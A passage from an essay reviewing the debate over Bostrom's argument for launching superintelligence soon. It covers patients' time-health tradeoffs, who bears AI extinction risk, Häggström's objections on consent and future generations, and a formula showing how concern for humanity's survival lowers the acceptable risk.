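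A study that Bostrom cites for another purpose provides similar evidence about sick people. Researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. People who make medical decisions for such patients underestimated how much the patients wanted to keep their time. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

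Bostrom uses the study to argue that very old people still value life. The study also suggests that many sick people would accept only a small risk of death for better health. A patient who would give up at most one month in twelve rates present health at no less than 11/12 of excellent health. For that patient, better quality of life alone would justify a risk of at most 8 percent if the alternative is never launching, and under 2 percent if safety work can cut the risk by a fifth each year. A younger person in severe daily pain might answer very differently, and nobody offered these patients youth or wealth. Still, healthy people should be careful about assuming that sick people have little to lose.

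#### Who takes the gamble

Poor and sick people will not decide how much risk to accept. Growiec and Prettner expect political leaders or the heads of AI companies to decide, and suspect that many of them are unusually willing to take existential risks. Competition could push them to take even more risk. Someone living on $1.95 a day in Malawi would face the same chance of being killed by AI as a chief executive in San Francisco, but would have less influence over whether it is launched and a weaker claim on the profits.

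Rich countries could also end most extreme poverty through cash payments of about $318 billion a year, with no risk of extinction. If the aim is to help the poorest people, it is hard to justify risking their lives on advanced AI before trying these payments.

But rich countries are not making these payments, so poor families can't choose them, and delaying AI would not change that. The payments would also do much less than a successful boom. Raising someone's income from $1.95 to $3.00 a day would not cure their back pain, and it adds about 0.17 steps on the Gallup ladder.

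This is a good reply to anyone who offers cash transfers as a reason for delay without expecting them to happen. But it also weakens the case for speed, because governments that won't make these payments may not share the gains from AI either. The prioritarian argument is most convincing for people with severe illnesses who could get a new treatment soon after its discovery. It is much weaker for the world's poorest people, who face the full risk at launch and may have to wait decades for the benefits.

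### Children, consent and the end of humanity

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's analysis is mostly about people's well-being and leaves out much of what they want. He cares about future generations and thinks most people would find the gambles in Bostrom's paper absurd. He thinks overriding their wishes on the basis of a formula would be a bad kind of paternalism. He also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a "deniability clause", because limiting the paper to people now alive lets him publish a case for speed and later say that he was only exploring one moral view.

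In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully accept. He pointed out that the paper's limited scope is stated in its subtitle, and that his earlier papers did the same for views that give great weight to future people. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but critics answered that some of his sentences, including the comparison with surgery, read like general conclusions. Bostrom accepted that people might well quote the paper misleadingly.

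Bostrom had already considered people's concern for their relatives, and he thinks the resulting wishes roughly cancel out. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more years to lose, while a young man might want an earlier one for his ailing father. Bostrom's calculations also include living children as people with futures of their own, but they leave out children not yet born and a parent's wish that the family and the wider world should carry on.

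Readers in the discussion said people also want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that most people already can't explain the devices they use, and that AI could help by giving better explanations. He agreed that people don't want the world to end, but said this belonged in a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write.

An original extension of the quality-only rule gives an idea of how much this omission matters. Let h be the value someone places on humanity surviving after their own death, relative to the value of their own future after a successful launch. A catastrophe then destroys 1 + h times as much, and launching beats never launching only if

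x < (1 − q₀/q₁) ÷ (1 + h).

If life becomes twice as good and a person cares as much about humanity's survival as about their own life, the highest risk they should accept falls from 50 to 25 percent. When safety work removes a fifth of the risk each year, the limit for launching today falls from 10 percent to less than 6. Someone who cares nine times as much about humanity's survival as about their own life should accept only about 1 percent.

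One participant in the discussion doubted that most people care this much, because birth rates are falling and politics is mostly about the needs of people now alive. Bostrom made a similar point about governments, which spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. They are right, and even a moderate concern for humanity's survival greatly lowers the acceptable risk.

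Häggström's other main objection is about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answered that an analysis of the odds need not settle who should choose, just as a surgeon can explain the odds without deciding for the patient. But nobody can opt out of a launch the way a patient can refuse an operation. Even if everyone followed the quality-only rule, a launch at 10 percent risk would be acceptable for the person at 0.5 but would expose the person at 0.9 to five times the risk they should accept.

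Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that catastrophe risk could stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a 50 percent chance of killing everyone is no worse than killing half of humanity for certain. If the survivors' lives became more than twice as good, the simple rule would favour killing the other half, which almost everybody would find monstrous.

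Bostrom replied that the formula shows when a launch raises expected well-being, not when it is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that a lottery would leave some people dead and others much better off. The critic replied that anyone who cares at all about the future should consider the chance of killing everyone worse, because the surviving half of humanity could rebuild after a lottery. Jones also notes that his model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population the same as a 10 percent chance of extinction, and that many people would want stricter limits for extinction.

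Critics also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way, leaving the people alive today out of their calculations. If five generations in a row had each accepted a 10 percent risk of extinction to make their own lives twice as good, humanity would have had a 41 percent chance of dying out.
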